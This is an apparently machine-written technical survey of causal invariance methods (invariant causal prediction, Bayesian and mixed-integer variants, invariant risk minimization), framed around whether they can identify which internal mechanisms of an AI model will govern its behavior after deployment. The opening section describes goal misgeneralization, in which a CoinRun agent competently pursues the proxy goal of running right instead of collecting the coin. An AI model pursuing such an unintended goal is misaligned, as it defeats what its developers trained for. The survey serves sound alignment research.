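# Can invariance across environments identify the internal mechanisms that will govern an AI model's behavior after deployment?

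## What does it mean for a mechanism to keep governing a model's behavior?

CoinRun is a simple platform game that machine-learning researchers use to study how game-playing programs perform on levels they were not trained on. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles in between. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. Collecting the coin earns the game's only reward and ends the level. The player, called an agent, is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and outputs a move. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network over many attempts so that moves that led to reward become more likely.

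Suppose that after training the agent reaches the coin on almost every level. It may be going to the coin or just going right. *CoinRun* (2023) defines *R* as a reward of 1 for getting the coin, and *R′* as a reward of 1 for reaching the right end of the level for the first time. On every training level *R* = *R′*, so the best policy (rule for choosing moves) for one is also the best for the other, and scores on those levels can't show which one the agent is pursuing. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues put the coin in random places after training, their agent generally ran past it to the end of the level (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

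The same problem arises for AI models in general. Developers test a model on one range of inputs, people then use it on another, and several internal mechanisms may explain the test results equally well. An environment is a setting that yields its own distribution of data, such as a hospital, a language of prompts or a set of game levels. (Reinforcement-learning researchers also use the word for the game itself.) Levels with the coin at the right end are one environment, and levels with the coin in a random spot are another. The training levels differ a lot in layout, but the coin is at the right end in all of them, so sorting them into groups can't separate the coin from the right end. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs of training or testing and those of deployment. The right end of a level is a spurious feature because it predicts where the reward will come from but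 doesn't produce the reward. "Go right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earns the same reward as the intended one in the training environments. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of such a goal in new situations.

The word "competent" in that definition excludes agents that fail because they lack capability, such as one that gets stuck at the first obstacle. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply the term only if the model still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, while its behavior fits some other goal and does not fit the intended one. Their definition does not require any internal representation of a goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe the same failure as a mismatch between the AI's internal representation of its goal and the goal that its developers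 used in training. The behavioral definition is easier to apply after the fact, since watching the agent is enough. Forecasting the failure requires more evidence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the agent's training history and its behavior on familiar inputs; another approach is to look inside the model.

Good training results can't rule the failure out. Shah and colleagues explain that two sets of parameter values for a network can both score well on the training data and still differ on the test data. Which one training finds depends on the network's built-in leanings and on chance, such as its random starting values. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal version. Suppose an intended objective *U* and a rival *Ũ* have exactly the same best policies in every training setting, but in some other setting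 every best policy for *Ũ* is very bad for *U*. Suppose also that training may return any capable agent that does best by *U* in the training settings. Then training may return an agent that does best by *Ũ* in every setting, and that agent will fail in the other setting. The proof is short and depends mostly on the assumption about training. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

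### Changes in the inputs and changes in the relation

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a vocabulary for what changes and what stays the same when a system moves from one environment to another. Its basic object is the structural causal model. This is a list of variables with a rule for each, which computes the variable from its direct causes and from a random term that stands for everything left out. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the rule for the variable *X*ᵢ as

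*X*ᵢ := *f*ᵢ(PA*ᵢ*, *U*ᵢ),

where PA*ᵢ* are its direct causes (its "parents") and *U*ᵢ is the random term, independent of the random terms of the other variables. An arrow from each cause to its effect turns the list into a diagram.

One of their examples is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations. Add a third variable, the fuel that households near the station burn for heating, and the diagram is a chain: an arrow runs from altitude to temperature and another from temperature to fuel. With invented numbers (kilometers, degrees Celsius, arbitrary units of fuel), the rules might be

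temperature := 15 − 6.5 × altitude + noise

fuel := 40 − 2 × temperature + noise.

An intervention can set a variable to a chosen value while the rest of the system runs as before. In the model, that value replaces the variable's own rule. Forcing fuel use to zero does not change the outside temperature, even though fuel use was an excellent predictor of it. Raising a station by a kilometer lowers the temperature by 6.5 degrees, which then raises fuel use by 13 units. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses the general definition, in which an intervention replaces at least one rule with another, and the new rule need not be a constant. A national insulation program that changes the fuel rule to 20 − 1 × temperature would count.

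Now treat two countries as two environments. Schölkopf and colleagues compare Austria and Switzerland, where the stations lie at different heights, so that the altitudes have different distributions. The temperature at a given altitude should be close to the same in both, because the same physics produces it. Here the inputs have changed and the relation has not. Suppose next that only the second country has the insulation program. Someone who predicts temperature from fuel will read 20 units as about 10 degrees in the first country and should read it as about 0 degrees in the second. That relation has changed, while the formula based on altitude still works in both places. (Even with identical insulation, the best guess from fuel would drift a little with the mix of altitudes. Fuel is a noisy sign of temperature, and a good guesser takes into account how common cold stations are.)

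The example relies on the independence of causal mechanisms, the assumption that changing one rule leaves the others unchanged. If this holds, the distribution of a target variable, given all its direct causes, stays the same under any intervention on the other variables, as long as nobody intervenes on the target itself. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), turned this fact into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction. In their notation, each environment *e* has its own distribution of predictors and target (*X*ᵉ, *Y*ᵉ), and the analyst doesn't need to know which intervention made one environment differ from another.

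In machine learning, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, and concept shift is a change in how the target relates to the inputs. Which of them the coin agent encountered depends on the choice of variables. If the whole screen is the input, the agent encountered covariate shift, because touching the coin still brings the reward and only the inputs have changed. It encountered concept shift if the input is just the position of the right end, since the relation between that position and the reward has changed.

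The whole-screen description also has a difficulty, because a screen with the coin halfway along the level never occurred in training, so the training data don't determine how such a screen relates to the reward. Chen and Xia (2026) make the general point in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where the inputs of two environments don't overlap, the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value, because the relation at inputs of probability zero can be anything. They repair the measure by comparing each new input mainly with nearby old ones, which requires a notion of distance between inputs. A trained network, however, outputs a move for any screen, and its move on an unfamiliar screen depends on how it computes that move.

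### Candidate mechanisms inside a network

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to an output. Only the activations change from one input to the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation layer by layer. The activations *a*⁽⁰⁾ are the input itself, each later layer is *a*⁽ˡ⁾ = *f*⁽ˡ⁾(*a*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where the function *f*⁽ˡ⁾ contains the weights, and the last layer is the output.

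A neural network's computation is already a causal diagram. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats each component of a network as a node between input and output, and uses "mechanism" as the causality literature does, to mean a chain of causes from input to output. Networks are convenient to study this way because researchers can read every rule exactly and set any activation to any value. But a diagram with millions or billions of nodes is too large for a person to understand, so researchers have to find a few larger variables that capture what matters.

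A single neuron, meaning one entry in a layer's list of activations, is often a poor candidate for a meaningful variable, since it may respond to capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers alike. Many researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a weighted sum of activations, such as *αa*₁ + *βa*₂ + …, and several directions together span a subspace. A layer can represent far more concepts as directions than it has neurons, if only a few are active on any given input. An internal feature is a direction or subspace that someone proposes as a meaningful variable. A circuit is a larger unit, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as a minimal part of the network's computation graph that is responsible for a given task.

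To find internal features, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from the activations. For the coin agent, a probe might predict whether the coin is to the left or right of the character. If the probe predicts this accurately, the activations contain the information. But as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe detects correlations, and the network may not use what the probe finds. Testing whether it does requires an intervention such as activation patching, which overwrites some activations with those from another input.

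Deployment of a frozen model, one that no longer learns, leaves all the weights as they were. In one sense, then, its mechanism cannot change, and the relation of output to full input is the same in every environment by construction. What can change is which parts of the computation decide the output. Imagine that the coin agent scores the move "right" as

*u* − 3 × max(0, *v*),

where *u* measures the open ground ahead and *v* measures how far behind the character a visible coin lies. On the training levels the coin is never behind, so *v* is never above zero and *u* settles every move. An analyst who studied only those levels would report, correctly, that *u* is responsible for the agent's behavior there. Put a coin behind the character and the silent term comes into play and may reverse the decision, although nobody has touched a weight. (An agent that goes on learning in use is a different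 matter, because its weights move as well.)

An internal feature keeps governing a behavior on new inputs only if changing the feature still changes the behavior in the same way and no other part of the network has taken over the decision. Researchers look for something similar when they search for a set of neurons that carries the entire effect of input on output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) represents that search as a chain of three variables: input, intermediate neurons and output.

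### What a model should use and what it does use

People often confuse the question of which features of the world a model should rely on with the question of which internal features it does rely on. The first depends on how the target comes about in the world, and the second on the network. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) distinguishes the two questions with two examples. A loan applicant wants to know why the lender's model made its prediction, however foolish the reason. A biologist who fits a model to biological data uses the model only to learn what causes what in the organism.

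The cause of reward and the cause of an agent's behavior can be entirely different. In CoinRun, reward comes from the coin and not from the right end of the level, yet an internal feature that tracks the right end may well produce the agent's moves, and the agent may not use the coin at all. Mueller and colleagues give an example from language models. A model may refuse a request because it represents toxicity, or because it represents something that often accompanies toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. They expect refusals caused by a representation of toxicity to generalize far more safely.

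A mechanism can be stable and still produce behavior that nobody wanted. An agent that runs to the right in every environment, always because of the same internal feature, has a perfectly stable mechanism and the wrong goal. Its behavior would be easy to predict, which is useful, but a developer would still have to decide whether it is the behavior anyone wanted.

Several environments might help answer the question about the world because a feature that merely accompanies the cause in one environment may not accompany it in another, while the cause still predicts the target in the same way. They might also help answer the question about the model. If internal features always vary together on one kind of input, we can distinguish them only where one changes without the other, as Joshi and colleagues note of sentiment and topic in text.

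## How can comparing environments reveal causes?

In a regression on data from one environment, an effect of the target can easily predict it better than its causes do. Data from a second environment may help distinguish the effect from the causes. Invariant causal prediction, a method developed by Peters and colleagues, relies on causal relations staying stable across environments. It looks for sets of predictors whose relation to the target is the same in every environment, then keeps only the predictors that appear in all of those sets.

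### The assumption, the test and the guarantee

Call the target *Y* and the predictors *X*₁ to *X*ₚ. In its linear version, the method assumes that some set *C* of the predictors satisfies the same equation in every environment *e*:

*Y*ᵉ = *μ* + Σ *γ*ⱼ*X*ⱼᵉ + *ε*ᵉ, where the sum runs over the predictors in *C*.

The constant *μ*, the weights *γ*ⱼ and the distribution of the noise *ε*ᵉ are the same in every environment. The noise must also be independent of the predictors in *C*. The predictors may have any distribution, and it may differ between environments.

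This assumption is not stated in terms of causes. But the direct causes of *Y* satisfy the equation and can serve as *C*, as long as no environment involves an intervention on *Y* and no hidden variable influences both *Y* and its causes.

The analyst tests whether each possible set of predictors, including the empty set, satisfies the assumption. Peters and colleagues offer two tests. The more thorough one leaves out each environment in turn, fits a regression to the others, and checks whether the errors in predicting *Y* in the omitted environment are larger than chance would allow. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals (the leftover errors) between environments. The method returns *Ŝ*, the intersection of all the sets that pass.

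The guarantee is that *Ŝ* contains only members of *C* with probability at least 1 − *α*, where *α* is the error rate the analyst chose for the tests, say 5%. To prove it, note that an intersection lies inside each of the sets that form it. So whenever *C* passes, *Ŝ* lies inside *C*. And *C* really does satisfy the assumption, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most *α*. Hence

P(*Ŝ* ⊆ *C*) ≥ P(*C* passes) ≥ 1 − *α*.

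This argument depends only on the test of *C* itself, so the analyst can test a million sets at the 5% level without the usual correction for multiple tests. If a weak test passes a set by mistake, that set can remove true causes from the intersection, but it can't add anything from outside *C* as long as *C* passes too.

Simulations agree with the proof. Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings and counted how often each method selected a false cause. Their own method's error rate stayed within the guaranteed 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But their method was the best at finding the complete set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

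### A worked example

Let *X*₁ have variance *e*², and let

*Y* := *X*₁ + noise of variance 1

*X*₂ := *Y* + noise of variance 1,

with all noise normal and centered on zero. So *X*₁ is the cause of *Y*, and *X*₂ is an effect of it. The environments differ only in *e*. Take two of them, *e* = 1 and *e* = 2. The table gives the least-squares weights for each set of predictors, and the mean squared error that remains.

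| Predictors | Weights, *e* = 1 | Weights, *e* = 2 | Error, *e* = 1 | Error, *e* = 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 | 5 | fails |
| *X*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | passes |
| *X*₂ | 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | fails |
| *X*₁ and *X*₂ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½ | ½ | passes |

With no predictors, the error is the variance of *Y*, which is *e*² + 1. With *X*₂ alone, the best weight is the covariance of *Y* and *X*₂ divided by the variance of *X*₂, or (*e*² + 1)/(*e*² + 2), which changes with *e*. The remaining error equals the same fraction. With both predictors, the formula for the best prediction doesn't contain *e*. The difference *X*₂ − *X*₁ is *Y*'s noise plus *X*₂'s noise. Because the two noises have equal variances, the best estimate of *Y*'s noise is half of that difference, and the prediction is *X*₁ + ½(*X*₂ − *X*₁) = ½*X*₁ + ½*X*₂.

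Two sets pass, {*X*₁} and {*X*₁, *X*₂}. Their intersection is {*X*₁}, the true cause.

Ordinary least squares on the pooled data would use both variables, because that halves the error variance in both environments. Suppose the variance of *X*₂'s noise rises to 25 in deployment. The error of the prediction ½*X*₁ + ½*X*₂ is half of *Y*'s noise minus half of *X*₂'s noise, so its variance is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 25 = 6.5. The predictor that uses *X*₁ alone still has an error variance of 1.

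The set {*X*₁, *X*₂} was perfectly invariant in the original environments but failed badly in a new one, because neither original environment had changed the link from *Y* to *X*₂. If one had, the set would have failed the test, since the best weight on *X*₂ falls from 1/2 to 1/26 when its noise variance is 25. From a pass, we can conclude only that a relation held under the particular changes in the environments tested. Using the intersection is more cautious, but it means dropping *X*₂, which doubles the error for no benefit if deployment resembles training.

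### Why the answer is often short or empty

With a single environment, the method never identifies a cause, because the empty set passes trivially and its intersection with any other set is empty. The result is much the same with two environments that hardly differ. Adding environments can only help, at least with unlimited data, because each one may cause more sets to fail, and the intersection of the sets that still pass can then be larger.

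Many sets can pass in practice. Peters and colleagues used records of 4,739 American pupils, with 13 attributes each, to study which attributes cause a pupil to finish a college degree. They had no experiment, so they made two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. Such a split is legitimate if the splitting variable is not an effect of the target, and distance could not be an effect of the degree because it came first. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only a pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had effects clearly different from zero across all of those 1,565 sets.

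Comparing environments can miss a true cause when another variable can substitute for it. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which *X*₁ and *X*₃ cause *Y*, and *X*₂ causes *X*₃. The environments disturb *X*₁ and *X*₂ but not the link from *X*₂ to *X*₃. Both {*X*₁, *X*₃} and {*X*₁, *X*₂} pass the invariance test, because *X*₂ predicts *X*₃ equally well in every environment. Only *X*₁ is in both sets, so the answer is {*X*₁}. This correctly identifies one cause but omits *X*₃, and {*X*₁} does not itself pass the test, so predictions of *Y* from *X*₁ alone may not be stable.

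The result also depends on the choice of test. In another example from the paper, *X*₁ causes both *Y* and *X*₂, and the best weight on *X*₂ alone is 1/5 in one environment and 4/5 in the other. The fast test misses this large difference because the pooled weight, ½, is too high for one environment and too low for the other by the same amount, and the residuals have identical distributions. Both {*X*₁} and {*X*₂} therefore pass, and the method returns no variables.

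When does the method find all the causes? Peters and colleagues prove that it does so, given unlimited data, in a linear model with normal noise if any of these conditions holds:

- For every variable except the target there is an environment that sets this variable alone to a fixed value other than its usual mean.
- For every variable except the target there is an environment that changes the noise of this variable alone, by rescaling or shifting it.
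- There are two environments, and in the second one the noise of all variables except the target changes at once, by independent random amounts.

The phrase "other than its usual mean" is needed because fixing a cause at its mean can leave the distribution of *Y* unchanged. Suppose *Y* := *X*₂ + *X*₃ + noise and *X*₃ := −*X*₂ + noise, where every term has mean zero. The two causes partly cancel, and if the noises of *X*₂ and *X*₃ have the same distribution, fixing either variable at zero does not change the distribution of *Y*. The empty set then passes, so neither cause appears in the answer.

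These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and one intervention can be enough. Suppose one direct cause of *Y* has an arrow from every other direct cause and no path to any of them. Then a single environment that disturbs this cause reveals all the direct causes, except in coincidental cases like the cancellation above. The worked example fits this description, since *X*₁ is the only cause and the environments disturb it. Disturbing an effect of *Y* is much less useful, because it rules out that effect as a cause but doesn't identify any of the actual causes.

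### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues also tested the method on yeast data that let them check its predictions against experiments. The data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary yeast as one environment and the altered strains as the other. When they tested whether gene A influences gene B, they left out the strain that lacked A and used it afterwards to check the prediction. They counted a predicted influence as correct if, in that strain, the activity of B fell into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. By this standard, 9.2% of all pairs count as real influences.

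The method identified eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. Each rival method's eight strongest candidates included one or two correct pairs. Random guessing would get five or more right less than once in a thousand tries.

Eight is a small number, and the score depended on the settings. A looser rule for how well the model had to fit gave 9 correct out of 21. Even that is far above 9.2%, and so was every other variant they tried. What the method lacked was reach. With about nine million pairs in the data, 9.2% comes to more than 800,000 influences, of which it found six. (The comparison is a little unfair. Many of those influences are indirect, and the researchers kept only results that named a single cause.)

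### When the target's own noise changes

Everything so far assumes that the rule generating *Y* is the same in every environment. Suppose that in the worked example the variance of *Y*'s noise is 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, while *e* is still 1 and 2. Predicting *Y* from *X*₁ alone now gives an error variance of 1 in the first environment and 3 in the second, so the true cause fails the test. Using both predictors also fails, because the best weight on *X*₂ changes from ½ to ¾. The empty set fails because the variance of *Y* changes from 2 to 7, and *X*₂ alone fails because its best weight changes from 2/3 to 7/8. Since no set passes, the method identifies no cause. This result is unhelpful but not false, and the analyst learns from it that the assumption was wrong.

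Worse, the method can report an effect as the cause. Suppose *X*₂ has no noise of its own and simply copies *Y*, as a good thermometer copies the temperature. Then *X*₂ predicts *Y* perfectly in both environments, even though *Y*'s noise differs between them. The sets {*X*₂} and {*X*₁, *X*₂} pass, {*X*₁} and the empty set fail, and the method reports *X*₂ as the cause. If *Y*'s noise had stayed the same, {*X*₁} would have passed too, and the intersection would have been empty. A nearly perfect copy carries the same risk when data are limited, because the remaining differences are too small for a test to detect.

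Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, even if the main assumption is violated, the answer still contains only direct or indirect causes of *Y* with high probability. Those further assumptions don't hold for an exact copy. For cases where an analyst suspects that the target was tampered with in a few environments, at most *V* of them, Peters and colleagues suggest letting a set pass if it is invariant in some group that includes all but *V* of the environments. This makes it easier for every set to pass, so the answer will tend to be shorter.

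### Autonomy and Woodward's account of causation

The idea long predates the method. In the 1930s and 1940s, econometricians including Ragnar Frisch and Trygve Haavelmo called an equation autonomous if it continues to hold when other parts of the economy change. Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) gives the example of a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. That relation would fail if anyone altered the engine or the road, but the laws of mechanics behind it would still hold. Similarly, an economist advising on a new policy needed to know which measured relations would stop holding because of the policy itself.

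The philosopher James Woodward made invariance central to an account of causation, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. A generalization connecting them describes a causal relation if it would continue to hold under at least some such interventions, though not necessarily all. For example, the length of a spring depends causally on the weight hanging from it, even though the formula relating the two fails when the weight is too heavy. For Woodward, invariance comes in degrees, and anyone claiming invariance should state the range of changes over which the generalization holds.

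Woodward's account explains what makes a relation causal in terms of what would happen under interventions. Invariant causal prediction, developed by Peters and colleagues, works in the other direction, starting from data in which a relation did or did not hold and inferring which variables are causes. It can test a relation only against the changes that the environments happened to contain, and in the worked example the range of those changes was too narrow to expose {*X*₁, *X*₂}.

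### The cost of the search

With *p* predictors there are 2ᵖ sets to test. Thirteen attributes give 8,192 sets, and thirty would give more than a billion. To reduce the work, an analyst can start with the smallest sets and stop if the empty set passes. The analyst can also limit the size of the sets, or screen the predictors first with an ordinary regression, at the risk of losing a true cause. In the yeast experiment, Peters and colleagues cut thousands of candidate genes to ten per target and tested sets of at most three.

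Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that finding invariant predictors is NP-hard, even with only two environments and unlimited data. The problem they studied is to decide whether any non-empty set of predictors has regression weights that are the same in both environments and not all zero. A shortcut that worked for every instance would also yield fast methods for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

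The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a question about environments. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "*v*₁ or not *v*₂ or *v*₅", and solving it means setting each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Three variables can take eight combinations of values, and seven satisfy a given clause. The proof creates a predictor for each of those seven and one extra predictor for the whole puzzle, so *k* clauses become 7*k* + 1 predictors. In the first environment, the predictors are uncorrelated and each has a weight of one. In the second, correlations between the predictors shift the weights, except in a set that contains the extra predictor and the predictor for exactly one combination per clause, with no contradictions among the combinations. Each invariant set therefore corresponds to one solution, so finding such a set solves the puzzle.

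The problem remains hard, in a slightly weaker technical sense, even when the data determine the right set uniquely, so the difficulty does not come from having too many answers to choose among. Finding an approximately invariant set is also hard, whereas fast approximate methods do reasonably well at finding a small set of good predictors. The result concerns the worst case, however, and real data may be easier.

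Gu and colleagues therefore propose a relaxation, which gives up exact invariance in general. It minimizes the average squared error plus a penalty

*γ* Σ *w*ⱼ|*β*ⱼ|,

where *β*ⱼ is the weight on predictor *j*, and *w*ⱼ measures how much predictions that use *j* vary between environments. In the cheapest version, *w*ⱼ looks at predictor *j* on its own. With *γ* = 0 this is ordinary least squares. With a large *γ* it gives the causal solution, provided that certain extra conditions hold. For the cheapest version, one of them is that the true causes are uncorrelated with each other in every environment.

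In the worked example, *X*₁ on its own has a weight of 1 in both environments, so it receives no penalty. The weight of *X*₂ on its own varies, so it does receive a penalty, and a large enough *γ* removes it from the model. Intermediate values of *γ* give a compromise. For example, reducing the weight on *X*₂ to ¼ and raising the weight on *X*₁ to ¾ increases the training error from 0.5 to 0.625, but reduces the error in the noisy deployment from 6.5 to about 2.1. For someone who expects deployment to differ from training, but not drastically, that may be better than either extreme. Invariant risk minimization also replaces the search, but with a training objective for a whole network.

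### Bayesian and mixed-integer methods

Several recent methods replace the yes-or-no tests with probabilities. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, start with a prior probability for each set of predictors. They then multiply it, for every data point, by the ratio

*g*(*y* | *x*) / *p*ₑ(*y* | *x*).

Here *x* stands for the predictors in the set, *g* is the relation fitted to all environments together, and *p*ₑ is the relation fitted to environment *e* alone. If the set is invariant, the two relations agree and the ratio stays near one; otherwise, the product of the ratios approaches zero as data accumulate. In the worked example, {*X*₁} and {*X*₁, *X*₂} would together have nearly all the probability, and the split between them would depend on the prior and chance. Since both sets contain *X*₁, the probability that *X*₁ belongs to the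 invariant set would approach one. The intersection gave the same conclusion, but here the analyst can also see that *X*₂ is undecided rather than excluded.

The exact calculation still has to evaluate all 2ᵖ sets of predictors. A faster approximation adjusts one probability per predictor, which let Wu and colleagues analyze the yeast data with all 6,169 genes as candidates and no screening. They report that it had the highest accuracy among the methods they compared.

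*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) fits one regression with all the predictors instead of testing sets of them. Each predictor has a separate weight in every environment, and these weights vary around a common mean. A predictor counts as invariant if its weights are clearly not zero and vary little between environments. This takes one model where the original method takes 2ᵖ tests, but it would fail to exclude *X*₂ in the worked example. A regression on both variables gives weights of ½ and ½ in every environment, so *X*₂ would count as invariant along with *X*₁. The intersection removed *X*₂ only because {*X*₁} passes without it, and this method never tests {*X*₁} alone.

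*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) assigns each predictor one of two roles. A predictor either has a single weight in the equation for *Y*, shared across environments, or responds to *Y*, with a separate weight in each environment. Differences between environments then count as evidence about a predictor's role. The proof that the right set of predictors is identifiable requires, among other conditions, that the link from *Y* to its effects vary between environments. That link does not vary in the worked example, so the result does not cover that case.

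Zhang and colleagues, in the mixed-integer paper, keep the exact search but organize it better. They score each set of variables by adding the squared differences between environments in its regression weights to the squared differences in its remaining error. The score is zero exactly when both are the same in every environment. To test whether a variable is a cause, they find the lowest score that any set without it can achieve. If that score is clearly above zero, every invariant set includes the variable, so it must be a cause. This method answers *p* questions instead of running 2ᵖ tests, although each question requires its own search.

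For *X*₁ in the worked example, the sets to consider are the empty set and {*X*₂}. The empty set scores (5 − 2)² = 9. The set {*X*₂} scores (5/6 − 2/3)² for its weight and the same for its error, a total of 1/18, or about 0.056. The method can therefore make a claim about *X*₁ only if the data can distinguish 0.056 from zero, which takes a fairly large sample. For *X*₂, the set {*X*₁} gives the lowest score, zero, so the method rightly makes no claim.

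The search is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables (here, whether each predictor is in or out) must be 0 or 1. The solver first lets these variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the score. It can then discard any family of sets whose lower bound is worse than the score of the best set found so far. In the worst case this still takes exponential time, as the hardness result implies it must if P ≠ NP, and the exact solver's running time rose steeply with the number of variables. A simpler procedure that adds or removes one predictor at a time was much faster and gave nearly the same estimates in the simulations, but its answer is not guaranteed to be the best.

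A second procedure in the same paper is meant to recover the whole set of causes by selecting, in effect, the invariant set that predicts best. In the worked example, it would tend to select {*X*₁, *X*₂}, the set that went wrong in deployment. The paper's recovery theorem excludes such cases by assuming that every set containing an effect of this kind fails in some environment. An analyst can't confirm this assumption from the data without already knowing which variables are effects.

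Zhang and colleagues tested both procedures on a physical, computer-controlled light tunnel with a lamp, two rotating polarizers and several sensors. The goal was to find which of 11 candidate variables affected the reading of an infrared sensor. Five were true causes: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. With up to ten environments of 1,000 measurements each, the procedure that looks for the whole set of causes best balanced finding true causes against avoiding false ones. The variable-by-variable test found fewer causes and made fewer mistakes, and it also did better than the original method of Peters and colleagues. Both procedures assume linear effects, but the polarizers' effects are not linear. A competing method based on neural networks doesn't assume linearity, but it found none of the causes even after running for more than a thousand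 seconds.

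## Can a network be trained to rely only on stable relations?

Testing every set of predictors is infeasible when the input is an image or a text. A grayscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which form 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets, a number with 237 digits. A faster search would not help much, because single pixels are the wrong variables. The same pixel may show a cow's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed set of pixels causes the label "cow". Similarly, the tenth token (a word or piece of a word) in one review is unrelated to the tenth token in another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that causes and effects exist among the things in front of the camera rather than among pixels.

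In invariant risk minimization (IRM), the network learns its own variables. For example, 80% of the cows in one country's photographs might stand on grass, and 90% in another's. A green background would predict "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, whereas the animal's shape should predict it equally well in both. IRM keeps data from different sources separate because shuffling it together before training, as developers usually do, destroys the information about which relations are stable.

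### One classifier for every environment

IRM divides the network into a representation Φ, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a classifier *w*, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Write *R*ᵉ for the average error, or risk, in environment *e*. The objective has two levels:

minimize Σ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

such that in every training environment *e*, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than *w*.

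The symbol ∘ means "apply Φ first, then *w*". The first line alone is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training on the pooled data. The second line rules out any representation whose best classifier differs between environments.

For the usual measures of error, this condition means that the average value of the target, given the representation, is the same in every environment. Unlike invariant causal prediction, IRM can therefore accept the true cause even when the target's noise changes. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with three variables:

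*X*₁ := noise of variance *s*

*Y* := *X*₁ + noise of variance *s*

*X*₂ := *Y* + noise of variance 1,

where *s* is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. For *X*₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in both. With both predictors, the best weights are 1/(*s* + 1) and *s*/(*s* + 1), or 1/11 and 10/11 in the first environment and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. A representation that keeps *X*₁ and drops *X*₂ satisfies the condition, and one that keeps both does not.

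ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives *X*₁ a weight of 1/16 and *X*₂ a weight of 15/16, so it relies almost entirely on the effect. Its average squared error is 15/16, compared with 15 for a predictor that uses *X*₁ alone. But one of the interventions in the paper sets *X*₂ to a million, and the ERM predictor would then be off by more than 900,000.

### Turning the condition into a penalty

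Solving the two-level problem directly would require a new optimization in every environment each time Φ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the condition with a penalty meant to measure how far *w* is from the best classifier in each environment, weighted by a number λ.

The squared distance between *w* and the environment's best classifier is the obvious measure, but it is hard to minimize by training. Suppose the representation multiplies *X*₂ by a small number *c*. The best classifier then needs a huge weight on *X*₂ to compensate, so the distance grows without bound as *c* approaches zero, then drops suddenly at *c* = 0, which is the correct solution. Training moves in small steps, so it would have to increase the distance to reach that solution.

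A smoother measure uses the gradient of the risk with respect to *w*. If *w* is the best classifier, this gradient is zero, because no small change to *w* lowers the risk. The gradient's squared length can serve as the penalty.

One loophole remains. Training could shrink the gradient without changing a single prediction, by making the numbers in Φ smaller and *w* correspondingly larger. Fixing *w* closes the loophole and costs nothing, because Φ can absorb any change that *w* would have made. Arjovsky and colleagues fix *w* at the number 1, so that Φ becomes the whole network and outputs the prediction itself. The result is

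minimize Σ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇*R*ᵉ(*w* · Φ)‖²] over Φ,

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to *w* at *w* = 1. In other words, multiply all the network's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1. If that would lower the risk in some environment, the penalty is positive. With λ = 0 the method is ERM.

The penalty is easy to check by hand in the three-variable example. For the predictor *aX*₁ + *bX*₂, half the gradient is

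*s* × [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1)] + *b*².

This can be zero at both *s* = 10 and *s* = 20 only if the bracket and *b*² are both zero. So *b* = 0, and *a* is either 1 or 0. The solution with *a* = 1 is the causal predictor. The other always outputs zero, and its higher risk rules it out.

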